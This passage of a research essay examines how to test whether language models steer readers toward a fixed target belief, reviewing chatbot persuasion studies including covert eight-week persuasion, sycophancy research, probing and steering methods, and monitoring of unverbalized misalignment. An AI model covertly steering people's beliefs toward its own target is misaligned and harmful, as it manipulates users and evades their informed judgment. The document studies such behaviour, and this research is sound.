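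It is also unclear how much the chatbot tailored its arguments in the second trial. Walter had GPT-4o record which arguments from the list came up in 274 conversations. The claim that immigration helps the economy grow appeared in 252 of them (92 percent). Readers' average starting opinion was close to the midpoint, so they were probably split fairly evenly. If the chatbot had used this claim only with readers who wanted less immigration, it would have appeared in about half of the conversations. Either the chatbot gave many readers arguments for both sides, or the readers brought up some of the arguments themselves. Sorting the counts by speaker and by the reader's starting opinion would show how much the chatbot compensated.

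### A fixed direction and a fixed endpoint

For the 20 percent weight, Burn-Murdoch cited *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), one of the largest studies of persuasion by chatbots. It reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue for, but not how convinced the reader should end up.

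Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combination of model and prompt moved people by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. Pushing everyone equally hard would produce much the same difference, because people who already agree have less room to move. The difference therefore doesn't show that the chatbots compensated by arguing harder with people who were further from the desired view. If the ratings behaved like probabilities, a text that moved a reader from 25 to 51 percent would multiply the odds by about 3.1. The same multiplier would move a reader at 75 percent to 90, a gain of only 15 points.

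Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued in the same direction whoever was reading. A model steering readers toward a fixed endpoint would raise doubts in those already past it. These models had no such endpoint, so even a complete breakdown of the results by starting attitude couldn't reveal one.

This may also help explain why personal information about the readers helped so little. It made the chatbots only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point, while extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51 percent more persuasive, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). When every reader needs to move in the same direction, a model can do well with almost no information about them. A model steering readers toward a fixed endpoint would need at least some indication of which side of it each reader was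 on.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static 200-word messages. This seems to conflict with Walter's result, but Walter's fixed text contained all ten arguments, while the chatbot in that study typically used four of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages packed with facts persuaded people most, so their static messages may have been less persuasive because they contained less information. To isolate the effect of tailoring, an experimenter needs fixed and tailored texts with about the same amount of evidence.

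In some experiments, the direction of persuasion depends on the reader's starting belief, but the chatbot still doesn't steer readers toward a fixed belief. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group used a version that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

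Supporters of basic income heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it, so the direction of the arguments compensated for each person's starting view. But the chatbot had no instruction to stop at the middle. The open conversation moved people by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. If everyone moved by that amount, a mild supporter at 3.3 would end at about 2.8 and a mild opponent at 2.7 would end at about 3.2, so they would swap sides. A chatbot aiming at the midpoint would bring both to 3. Velez and colleagues also chose a direction at random for people who started out neutral, so the chatbot tried to move them away from the middle.

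How far people moved also gives no evidence of an endpoint. A chatbot steering people toward the midpoint should move them further if they start further away. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert effect didn't vary with distance from the midpoint, and the effect of the open conversation was, if anything, smaller for people with stronger views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) similarly found, in the conversations of 336 people, that those with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while those with extreme views could become more entrenched.

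Velez and colleagues' results also show why the experimenter has to measure what the chatbot wrote. Without that record, someone could easily mistake a difference in the text for a difference in the readers. The covert version moved opponents of basic income more than supporters, but the open conversation did the reverse. This is probably related to how often the covert chatbot had a chance to bring up the policy. It raised basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it, and its arguments against often began by granting the policy's benefits. About 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

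Like PersuasionTrace, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses a chatbot that argues against each person's initial view. The paper cautions that changes between the first and last ratings don't measure persuasion alone. Regression to the mean also moves ratings in the direction the chatbot argues for. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each group with people who used an ordinary chatbot over the same period.

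### How much of the full test each study ran

The table compares the main studies with what a full test of compensation requires. Most of the topics are policy questions with no correct answer, so the fifth column shows whether the experiment could separate a target belief from the chatbot's own view of the issue. Two studies gave the chatbot no aim, but neither included a fixed-text comparison or measured what human readers believed. The studies that compared tailored writing with a fixed text told the chatbot what to argue for.

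| Study | Varied starting beliefs | Measured the text | Fixed-text comparison | Target separated from the truth | No assigned aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-Murdoch, *Financial Times* | Yes, with simulated users | Only the position of the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Yes, but together with political identity | Yes | No | No target found | Yes |
| Walter, Ukraine trial | Yes, but nobody at the target | No | No | Yes, the researcher chose the midpoint | No |
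| Walter, immigration trial | Yes, but nobody at the target | Counted arguments, but not by starting belief | Yes | Yes, the researcher chose the midpoint | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Checked facts, but not compensation | Yes, with shorter texts | No endpoint | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | Counted mentions of the topic | No | No endpoint | No |

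## Changing the model's internal estimate of the reader

A model can compensate for a reader's starting belief only if something inside it depends on that belief and so serves as an estimate of it. The experiments so far change this estimate by changing the prompt. An experimenter who can edit the model's internal activity could instead leave the prompt alone, change the estimate directly, and see whether the model compensates for the altered estimate in the text it writes.

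Suppose a reader is 50 percent sure that the bridge is safe, and a model aiming for 60 percent estimates this correctly. It writes an essay that multiplies the reader's odds by 1.5. If the experimenter changes the model's estimate to 80 percent, the model should write an essay that multiplies the odds by 0.375, which would bring a reader at 80 percent down to 60 percent. The actual reader is still at 50 percent, so they end up near 27 percent. The table gives this reader's final belief for each of the imaginary writers.

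| Writer | Estimate left at 50% | Estimate changed to 80% | Estimate changed to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at 60% | 60% | 27% | 86% |
| Closes half the gap | 55% | 38% | 71% |
| Same text for all | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Advocate | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Sycophant | 50% | 67% | 33% |

No published study seems to have run this test on a reader's belief in a claim, though several have edited something related.

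If the estimate guides the text, raising it should lower the reader's final belief, and vice versa. An error in the predicted direction would be strong evidence for this, because an edit that merely spoiled the essay should leave the reader near 50 percent, or move them the same way whether the experimenter raised or lowered the estimate. The most obvious side effect of raising the estimate would be to make the model more confident in the bridge too, but that would make the essay more reassuring and raise the reader's belief. Differences in readers' tone or politics can't explain the result either, because the prompt stays the same.

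In a conversation, the result depends on how the experimenter edits the estimate, because the model responds to its estimate rather than to the reader's actual belief. Suppose the edit always multiplies the estimated odds by 4, like a thermometer that reads a few degrees too high. The model would stop when its estimate reached 60 percent, although the reader's actual belief would be 27 percent. If the edit instead holds the estimate at 80 percent, like a stuck thermometer, each message would multiply the reader's odds by 0.375, and the reader's belief would fall to 27, then 12, then 5 percent.

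Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model has an aim. A model that corrects errors toward documents supporting 60 percent would write the same misdirected essay, and so might one that has merely learned to pair confident readers with alarming essays. The experimenter would still need the behavioural controls described earlier.

### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that predicts something about the text from the activations. For the bridge, the experimenter would record the activations *h* for many readers with known starting beliefs, then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

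estimated log-odds = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes as close as possible to the readers' true log-odds. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it changes the probe's reading.

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by an amount *δ* is

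*δ* × *w* / (*w* · *w*)

Moving the estimate from 50 to 80 percent requires a *δ* of 1.39. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a general form of this rule to set a model's beliefs about which hidden state is generating a sequence. Another common direction is the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts, such as prompts from readers at 80 percent and prompts from readers at 50 percent.

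*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, uses two comparisons that help to interpret the result. The first deletes the direction by replacing each activation's position along it with the average position. In the bridge experiment, the model would then have the same estimate for every reader, so its essays should stop varying with starting belief. The second adds a random direction of the same size to check whether any change of that size would have altered the text.

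Probes can find information that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* tests for this in Llama-2-7B with a direction for people's birth years. It copies one person's position along the direction into a prompt about someone else, then checks whether the decade the model predicts moves to match. Probes fitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights) tend to find directions that fail such tests. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), none of seven ways of choosing a direction for steering toward correct answers consistently changed success on new questions, although the evaluations were small.

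The same edit can also have opposite effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that steering moved a model's answers to questions about chakras one way in an empty prompt and the other way after a long conversation. In a compensation experiment, such a reversal could make a compensating model look sycophantic. Experimenters should therefore test the direction in the kind of conversation where they plan to use it.

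Stronger steering isn't always more effective. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) used steering to inject a false belief into stories about where a character would look for an object. At a strength of 4, the model gave the alternative location in 31.1 percent of its answers and named neither location in 3.6 percent. At a strength of 6, it gave the alternative location in only 10.7 percent and named neither in 58.7 percent. The paper also attributes the model's success to a general mechanism for detecting divergence. A direction that seems to encode "this reader is 80 percent sure" might therefore encode only that the reader disagrees with the documents.

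A subtler problem is that the activations may already contain the model's plans for the essay. If the model usually writes alarming essays for confident readers, a probe trained to detect confident readers might instead detect the plan to write something alarming. Steering along the probe's direction would then produce the predicted essay without changing the model's estimate of the reader. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) had a similar problem because the beliefs it edited overlapped with the model's next-word predictions, so it also steered in a direction that left those predictions unchanged. For the bridge, the experimenter could train the probe on conversations in which readers reveal what they think of the bridge but ask for a recipe, so that the model has no essay to plan.

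Before collecting essays, the experimenter should apply the edit in separate copies of the conversation and ask the model three questions: how likely the reader thinks the bridge is to be safe, how likely the reader thinks the museum is to open on time, and how likely the model itself thinks the bridge is to be safe. Only the first answer should change. It would also be better to convey the reader's starting belief through clues than as a percentage, because the model could use a number in the prompt to undo the edit.

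### Editing what a chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to read and change a chatbot's internal model of its user. The researchers built a chatbot with a dashboard and observed people using it. They didn't expect the internal model to be perfectly reliable, and compared the dashboard to early car fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. This and most other early work concerned characteristics such as age and gender, not the user's beliefs.

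In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score prompts from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions about the user, including that the user wanted validation, was right, or knew more about the situation than the model did. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. When they added an instruction to make a particular assumption or its opposite, the readings changed in the expected direction for 61 of the 63 probes.

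Steering the model toward the assumption that users wanted validation or emotional support generally made its replies more validating, while steering it toward the assumption that they wanted information or practical help made its replies less validating. Steering toward the assumption that users wanted objectivity made replies more evasive, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues expected. They attribute this to less objective replies being more opinionated and therefore more direct, but the unexpected result shows that an experimenter can't safely infer a direction's effect from its label.

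Cheng and colleagues also compared editing the model's assumption about the user with editing the sycophantic behaviour directly. Both reduced sycophancy about equally, but directions trained on sycophancy itself lowered a separate measure of answer quality by more than 50 percent in the worst case, compared with about 10 percent for the assumption directions. This suggests that the sycophantic replies depend partly on what the model assumes about the user.

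The evidence is weaker for the kind of question that a bridge experiment would use. Steering had small, noisy effects on whether the models corrected false factual claims, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Giving the model inspection documents would reduce that problem. Many of the probes also predicted one model's scores from another model's activations, such as Gemini's scores from Llama's, so they may have picked up features of the prompt's wording. Cheng and colleagues note that their results don't show that each assumption corresponds to a unique internal state.

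Pradhan and colleagues ran what seems to be the experiment closest to the proposed one. They scored the advice of six models and trained probes on the three whose activations they could access. The probes detected whether the user's lean matched the side the model took when forced to choose. On public policy, Ministral's replies followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent.

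Pradhan and colleagues then steered the models against their own side, using the difference between average activations when user and model agreed and when they disagreed. On the scale from −4 to +4, with positive scores now favouring the model's own side, Qwen's average reply went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's average also reversed, while the third model, Muse, barely moved. When they steered only the conversations in which the user disagreed with the model, the replies shifted toward the user's view. A random direction of the same size didn't produce this shift. About half of Ministral's replies became garbled at full strength, but at half strength 96 percent stayed readable and moved the same way.

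The edited signal depends on both the reader's lean and the model's own side, so it isn't an estimate of the reader's belief. It is closer to the gap between the reader and a target, which a compensating model would have to close. But the users only leaned one way or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the models would push less as a reader approached some endpoint, or push back once the reader passed it.

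Deleting the direction changed nothing, perhaps because the models also encoded the same information elsewhere. A deletion that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use an estimate. When the prompt told the models to argue for a given side, probes could still read the agreement signal, but steering barely changed the arguments, so a signal can be present and have little effect on the text.

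### A rhyme planned in advance

A model aiming at a final belief would need to let a future state influence what it writes now. In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that found something similar within a line of verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they injected the activity for a chosen word, and the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. The earlier part of the line changed to fit the new ending.

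In 2026, *What's the Plan?* used simpler methods on many more models and found that steering could change the rhyme a model produced or the answer it gave to a question. Claude is therefore not the only model that plans for an upcoming word.

In the experiment, changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it, which is good evidence that the model plans its wording. This isn't evidence that it plans its effect on readers, because the planned word becomes part of the model's own text, and the model can reach it whether or not anyone reads the poem. To plan for a target belief, the model would have to forecast how the text will change someone else's mind.

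### Looking for an internal target

A model that works like a thermostat would need an estimate of the reader's starting belief, a target belief, a forecast of what the reader will believe after reading, and a comparison between the forecast and the target. Editing each one should have a different effect. In the table, the experimenter holds one quantity at a chosen value while the model writes for Bayesian readers.

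| What the experimenter holds fixed | Final belief of reader at 20% | Reader at 50% | Reader at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated starting belief, at 80% | 9% | 27% | 60% |
| Target, at 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast of final belief, at 60% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the model's forecast already matches its target, so the model doesn't argue and the readers' beliefs don't change. Holding the forecast at 30 percent should instead make the model keep adding reassurance long after the reader's belief has reached the target.

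These edits must hold a quantity at one value rather than shift it by a constant. Adding 1.39 to every estimated starting log-odds has the same effect on the essays as subtracting 1.39 from the target, because the push depends only on the difference between the target and the estimate. Either shift would bring all three readers to 27 percent. The experimenter could tell the two shifts apart by asking the model what the reader believes, since only the first should change the answer.

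Deleting the target might replace it with the average target across the claims used to find the direction. If that average was 50 percent, readers would end up at 50 percent, and the model would still be compensating. Deleting the comparison would give every reader the essay meant for an average gap, so the slope of push on starting log-odds would become zero. After either deletion, the model should still be able to report the reader's belief and argue well when told to. If it can't, the deletion has damaged other abilities as well as the aim.

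The final log-odds, the target, and the gap between the target and the starting log-odds are harder to find in the model's activations than the starting log-odds alone. The final log-odds are the sum of the starting log-odds and the push, so a probe that can read both can add them itself, even if the model never does. A probe can't find a target that never varies. If the target is constant, the gap is a constant minus the starting log-odds, so a probe for the gap would find the same information as a probe for the starting log-odds.

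The experimenter therefore needs runs with different targets, such as runs of the instructed models proposed earlier as positive controls. The experimenter must then check whether the direction also works in a model with no instructions. Some prompts should mention 30, 60 or 90 percent for an unrelated reason, because otherwise the probe might detect only the number.

Once the experimenter has a candidate for the comparison, they can test it with a method from *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. That paper kept its steering in place but restored one downstream part of the model's activity to its original value, to see whether the effect reversed. It also copied that part from a steered run into an ordinary one. For the bridge, the experimenter would raise the estimated starting belief to 80 percent and then restore the comparison to its original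 value. If the estimate acts through the comparison, the essay should return to normal. Copying the altered comparison into an ordinary run should be enough to produce the alarming essay.

The search could fail even in a model that compensates to reach a target, because the target need not be a separate part of the model. The speed that a Watt governor maintains depends on the design of the whole mechanism, and no single component represents it.

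### Translating activity into text

Probes can find only what the experimenter thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which instead describe a model's activations in text. One copy of the model turns the activations into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate. The reconstructions account for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

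Researchers have already used this tool to find a case where a model apparently misjudged its reader. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They traced the behaviour to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in other languages. Training on this data could have produced both the representation and the Russian replies, so the case doesn't prove that the representation caused the replies.

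The tool can also reconstruct activations from a description, which makes it possible to test such causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and editing the rest to match. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, then steered the model with the difference between the two. The rhyme changed about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. An experimenter could similarly change "the user doubts the bridge" to "the user trusts the bridge" and see whether the essay becomes more alarming.

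The descriptions can also contain false details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the passage. Themes are usually more accurate than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. A description that mentions wanting to reassure a doubtful reader would therefore be worth following up, but a single mention of "60 percent" would be weak evidence without an intervention.

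Another kind of tool, called a lens, reads a model's intermediate activations as individual concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved lens in *Circuits Updates*. In results they describe as preliminary, it more reliably revealed the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning. Such a lens might help locate a forecast of the reader's final belief that the model never states in the essay.

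Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why these tools have become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a target belief might never appear in text an experimenter could read. As of December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Its current work includes inspecting models' activations directly to monitor for misalignment that the models don't put into words.

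## What a positive or a negative result would show about goals

Suppose the result is positive, and a model's essays bring both doubters and believers to about 60 percent confidence in a claim. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model has a goal, because they could mean different things by "goal."

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is dependence, which means that the text varies with what the reader believes. A stronger claim is compensation, which means that this variation also offsets differences in readers' starting beliefs. An even stronger claim is selection for effect, which means that the model produces one text rather than another because of how it predicts the text will change the reader's belief. The strongest claim is that this aim belongs to the model itself, not to a character it is imitating.

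| Claim | Results that support it | What could still explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Essays vary with the reader's belief about the bridge, beyond any variation with the belief about the museum | Sycophancy |
| Compensation | The push falls as starting belief rises and turns negative above the target; swapping the essays drives readers apart | A habit of balance, or learned associations between readers and tones |
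| Selection for effect | Compensation stops when the essay can't affect the reader; editing the model's estimate of the reader misdirects the essay | Imitation of a writer who has the aim |
| The model's own aim | The same target appears whichever author the prompt describes | A default character that the model keeps playing underneath |

Compensation can be a side effect of giving each reader whichever facts they seem to lack. Readers' beliefs would then converge even if the model wasn't aiming for any particular belief. Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference between a goal and a side effect with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance and also destroys a neighbour's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the insurance money anyway. Similarly, a model that only fills gaps in readers' knowledge should keep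 doing so even when their final belief is guaranteed.

Showing that a model chooses its words for their effect on readers' beliefs doesn't show whether its target is fixed or follows the evidence. A model that aims to make readers' beliefs accurate also chooses its words for that effect.

### How much a control adds

If a model steering readers toward a fixed belief would show compensation with probability 0.9, and a model truthfully correcting errors would show it with probability 0.6, then compensation favours steering by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who thought steering 10 percent likely and truthful correction 90 percent likely should raise their estimate for steering to about 14 percent after seeing compensation.

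Now suppose the experimenter attaches inspection documents that support 30 or 90 percent, so that the target of 60 percent differs from the truth. Assume that a steering model would still compensate toward 60 percent with probability 0.8, and an error-correcting model with probability 0.1, perhaps because it gives the documents little weight. Compensation toward 60 percent would then favour steering by 8 to 1 and raise the same 10 percent prior probability of steering to 47 percent. The experimenter shouldn't multiply this ratio by the earlier one, because a model that compensates toward 60 percent has also compensated, and multiplying would count that evidence twice.

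Repeating the experiment adds less evidence than an independent test would, because a model that distrusts one set of inspection documents will probably distrust the next. Two independent results that each favored steering by 8 to 1 would together favor it by 64 to 1. But if an error-correcting model that misled the experimenter once would do so again 70 percent of the time, and a steering model would repeat its result 90 percent of the time, the second result contributes a factor of about 1.3, for a total of about 10 to 1.

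Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers separated two goals in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent's play was consistent with seeking either the coin or the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin.

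These ratios don't help establish the strongest claim, that the model has its own aim. If a model imitating a writer who steers would be just as likely to pass the document control as a model with its own aim, passing favours neither explanation.

### What the same behaviour can hide

There is also a mathematical limit on inferring what a system has learned from what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models of the disease fit every result observed so far. Then some patients start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. For these patients, one model predicts that A succeeds in 20 percent of cases and B in 80 percent, while the other predicts 80 percent for A and 40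 percent for B. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and that can't be determined from its past behaviour.

Two language models could write the same essays for every reader in an experiment even if one assumes that readers respond to evidence and the other assumes that they respond to a calm tone. The models would start to differ once readers saw only a list of facts. Bellot and colleagues find that an observer can generally rule out more when the new condition was already common in the data, so it makes sense to test the model with readers like those it will meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also proves that, under some conditions, a model of the world can account for an agent's behaviour and still differ from the true one.

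Evidence that a model can predict its effect on readers may be stronger when it comes from a long conversation than from a single essay. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach many long, multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof gives no useful guarantee for goals that take only one step. Readers are much messier than the environments in the proof, so it supports this comparison only by analogy.

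### Three views on measuring goals

Researchers disagree about whether goal-directedness is something an experiment can measure at all. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal stated in the prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

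The models' abilities were estimated from separate subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most models measured the blocks carefully when asked only for their heights, but took fewer measurements when they also had to build something. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

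In the bridge example, suppose random essays leave readers an average of 1.4 from the target in log-odds, the model's essays leave them 0.6 away, and the model is skilled enough at estimating beliefs and writing essays of a requested strength to get them within 0.3. Its score is then (1.4 − 0.6)/(1.4 − 0.3), or 0.73. But Everitt and colleagues score only assigned goals, and a compensation experiment is meant to detect a goal that nobody assigned. An experimenter could put a suspected target of 60 percent into the formula, but a target of 55 percent, only 0.2 away in log-odds, would get a similar score.

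Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. A tennis player could be trying to win a match or to win it by some margin, and many such descriptions can fit the same play. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and a score only reflects how well a particular formal model fits the system.

The description of a goal can be finer than any experiment can check. A model aiming for exactly 60 percent would move a reader at 57 percent up to 60, multiplying the reader's odds by 1.13, while a model aiming for anywhere from 55 to 65 percent would not try to change that reader's belief. Few experiments could detect the difference. But experimenters can often distinguish between goals that differ more, such as targets of 60 and 90 percent.

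Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside models, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the edits described in the previous section, because those edits work within a single network.

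*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice usually moves the way it chooses but sometimes slips the opposite way. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the opposite way, and the mouse learned this, it would step away from the cheese to reach it. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

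This definition suggests another control for the bridge experiment, in which the prompt describes a contrary reader whose belief always moves against what an essay argues. To bring such a reader from 20 to 60 percent, the model should write an alarming essay, with evidence that would normally divide the odds by 6. A model that has only learned to reassure doubters would write a reassuring one. A truthful model might refuse to argue for the opposite of the intended conclusion, though, so failing this control wouldn't rule out selection for effect.

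### A lookup table and a predictor

The three views differ on a system that compensates without working anything out. One example would be a lookup table that stores a finished essay for every prompt the experimenter might send, with essays that compensate perfectly toward 60 percent. The computer would only find the matching entry and print it.

If the prompt assigns the 60 percent target, the lookup table gets the maximum score on Everitt and colleagues' measure, because it performs as well as its stored essays allow. It isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because its entries stay the same if readers start responding differently. But the person who filled it in would have chosen other essays if they had known that readers responded differently, so the table and the process that created it together count as an agent. In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, "it aims at 60 percent"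 can be a good description because it predicts what the computer will print, and there is no further fact about whether the table really has that aim.

Kenton and colleagues' answer seems the most useful here because it locates the selection for effect in the mind of the person who filled in the table. It doesn't help an observer detect the table from outside, since the table could also contain entries for contrary readers. Okasha distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how an observer can tell that it is. Perfect compensation can be evidence of selection for effect without being the same thing.

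The size of the lookup table can help an observer tell whether a model is using one. The table needs 25 entries to cover the 25 combinations of beliefs about the bridge and the museum, and each additional yes-or-no condition doubles that number. With 20 additional conditions, it needs about 26 million. A model that responds correctly to combinations it has never encountered is therefore probably working out its response. Editing the model's estimate of the reader would also help distinguish the two, because the lookup table has no such estimate.

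A more realistic case is a predictor trained on the work of writers who compensate. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and that training on text teaches them how writers' beliefs and goals affect what they write. Such a model could represent a teacher's aims when predicting a teacher's words, or a barrister's aims when predicting a barrister's.

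If this predictor were told to bring readers to 60 percent, it might score well on Everitt and colleagues' measure, but the score wouldn't show whether the aim was the predictor's or the teacher's. For Rajcic and Søgaard, both descriptions could be valid if both predict the text. Kenton and colleagues' definition makes the training relevant. If pupils had responded differently to reassurance, the human teachers would have adapted their writing, and the predictor would have learned different habits. But training rewarded the predictor only for matching the teachers' words, so the effects of its own essays on readers played no part. The contrary reader would test whether the predictor learned only the teachers' habits or also how they chose what to write.

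Chat training is different, because changes in how raters respond would change the rewards and therefore the finished model. This can happen even if no person rates the text directly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system designed to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, so that it has no reason to change their opinions. If that model were fitted to past clicks, a change in how content affects opinions would still change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Similarly, an automatic grader fitted to people's past ratings could make chat training depend indirectly on readers' reactions.

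A trained model may track something other than what its training rewarded. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down to keep the light around them roughly constant, though this probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators. Similarly, chat training could reward high ratings but produce a model that keeps readers' beliefs steady.

### The model and the characters it plays

To establish the strongest claim, an experimenter would have to find an aim that doesn't come from any character the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that no such aim exists, because a chatbot can play a character who appears to have goals, but the system generating the characters has none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly questions whether a system without an identity of its own can pretend. If no such aim exists, the strongest claim is false for every language model,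 whatever the experiments find.

Anthropic considers a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the helpful assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system or a neutral simulation, and all goals belong to the characters running on it. In between, training might produce a simple "router" that selects characters based on the results they produce, even if no character has those results as a goal.

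A router could produce compensation in the bridge experiment. It might choose a comforting engineer to write to doubters and a strict safety inspector to write to believers. Neither character would aim for 60 percent, but the choice between them would move readers toward that figure. The experimenter could check for this by assigning the engineer to every reader. If a router is responsible, the compensation should disappear.

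*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a character contributes from what the model contributes. Six models played the characters in 40 stories, starting partway through each plot. At 3,846 decisions, the researchers removed the character's personality and goals, kept the relevant facts, and looked at what the model did instead. About three times in four, the model's default action was one the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character. The stories all became cooler and left their conflicts unresolved, and only seven of 240 ended with a goal achieved.

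The same method would work for essays about the bridge. If the essays still bring readers to 60 percent after the experimenter deletes the description of the author, that author isn't the source of the aim. But Zhang and colleagues measure the trained assistant's behaviour as the default, and that assistant may itself be a character. The method can therefore rule out particular characters as the source of the aim, but it can't show that the aim belongs to the model itself.

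Whether an aim belongs to the assistant character or to the network may not matter much to a reader. Even *Role-Play with Large Language Models* says that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when the role-play has real effects. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens when the prompt changes, because an aim that belongs to the character might disappear when the model plays someone else, while one that belongs to the network should persist.

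### When the experiment finds no compensation

A model that doesn't compensate may simply lack the ability to. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a fairly small model the task of reaching a square on a grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, although the goal stayed the same. Someone who saw only its moves on the hardest grids might have concluded that it had hardly any goal. o3's failure in MindGames when it couldn't see the reader's state could be misread in the same way.

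A negative result is easier to interpret if a parallel set of prompts tells the model which belief to steer readers toward. If the model can't compensate even with that instruction, its failure to compensate without it is almost no evidence about its aims. A model that can compensate may also fail to do so because it doesn't make the effort. In Everitt and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once.

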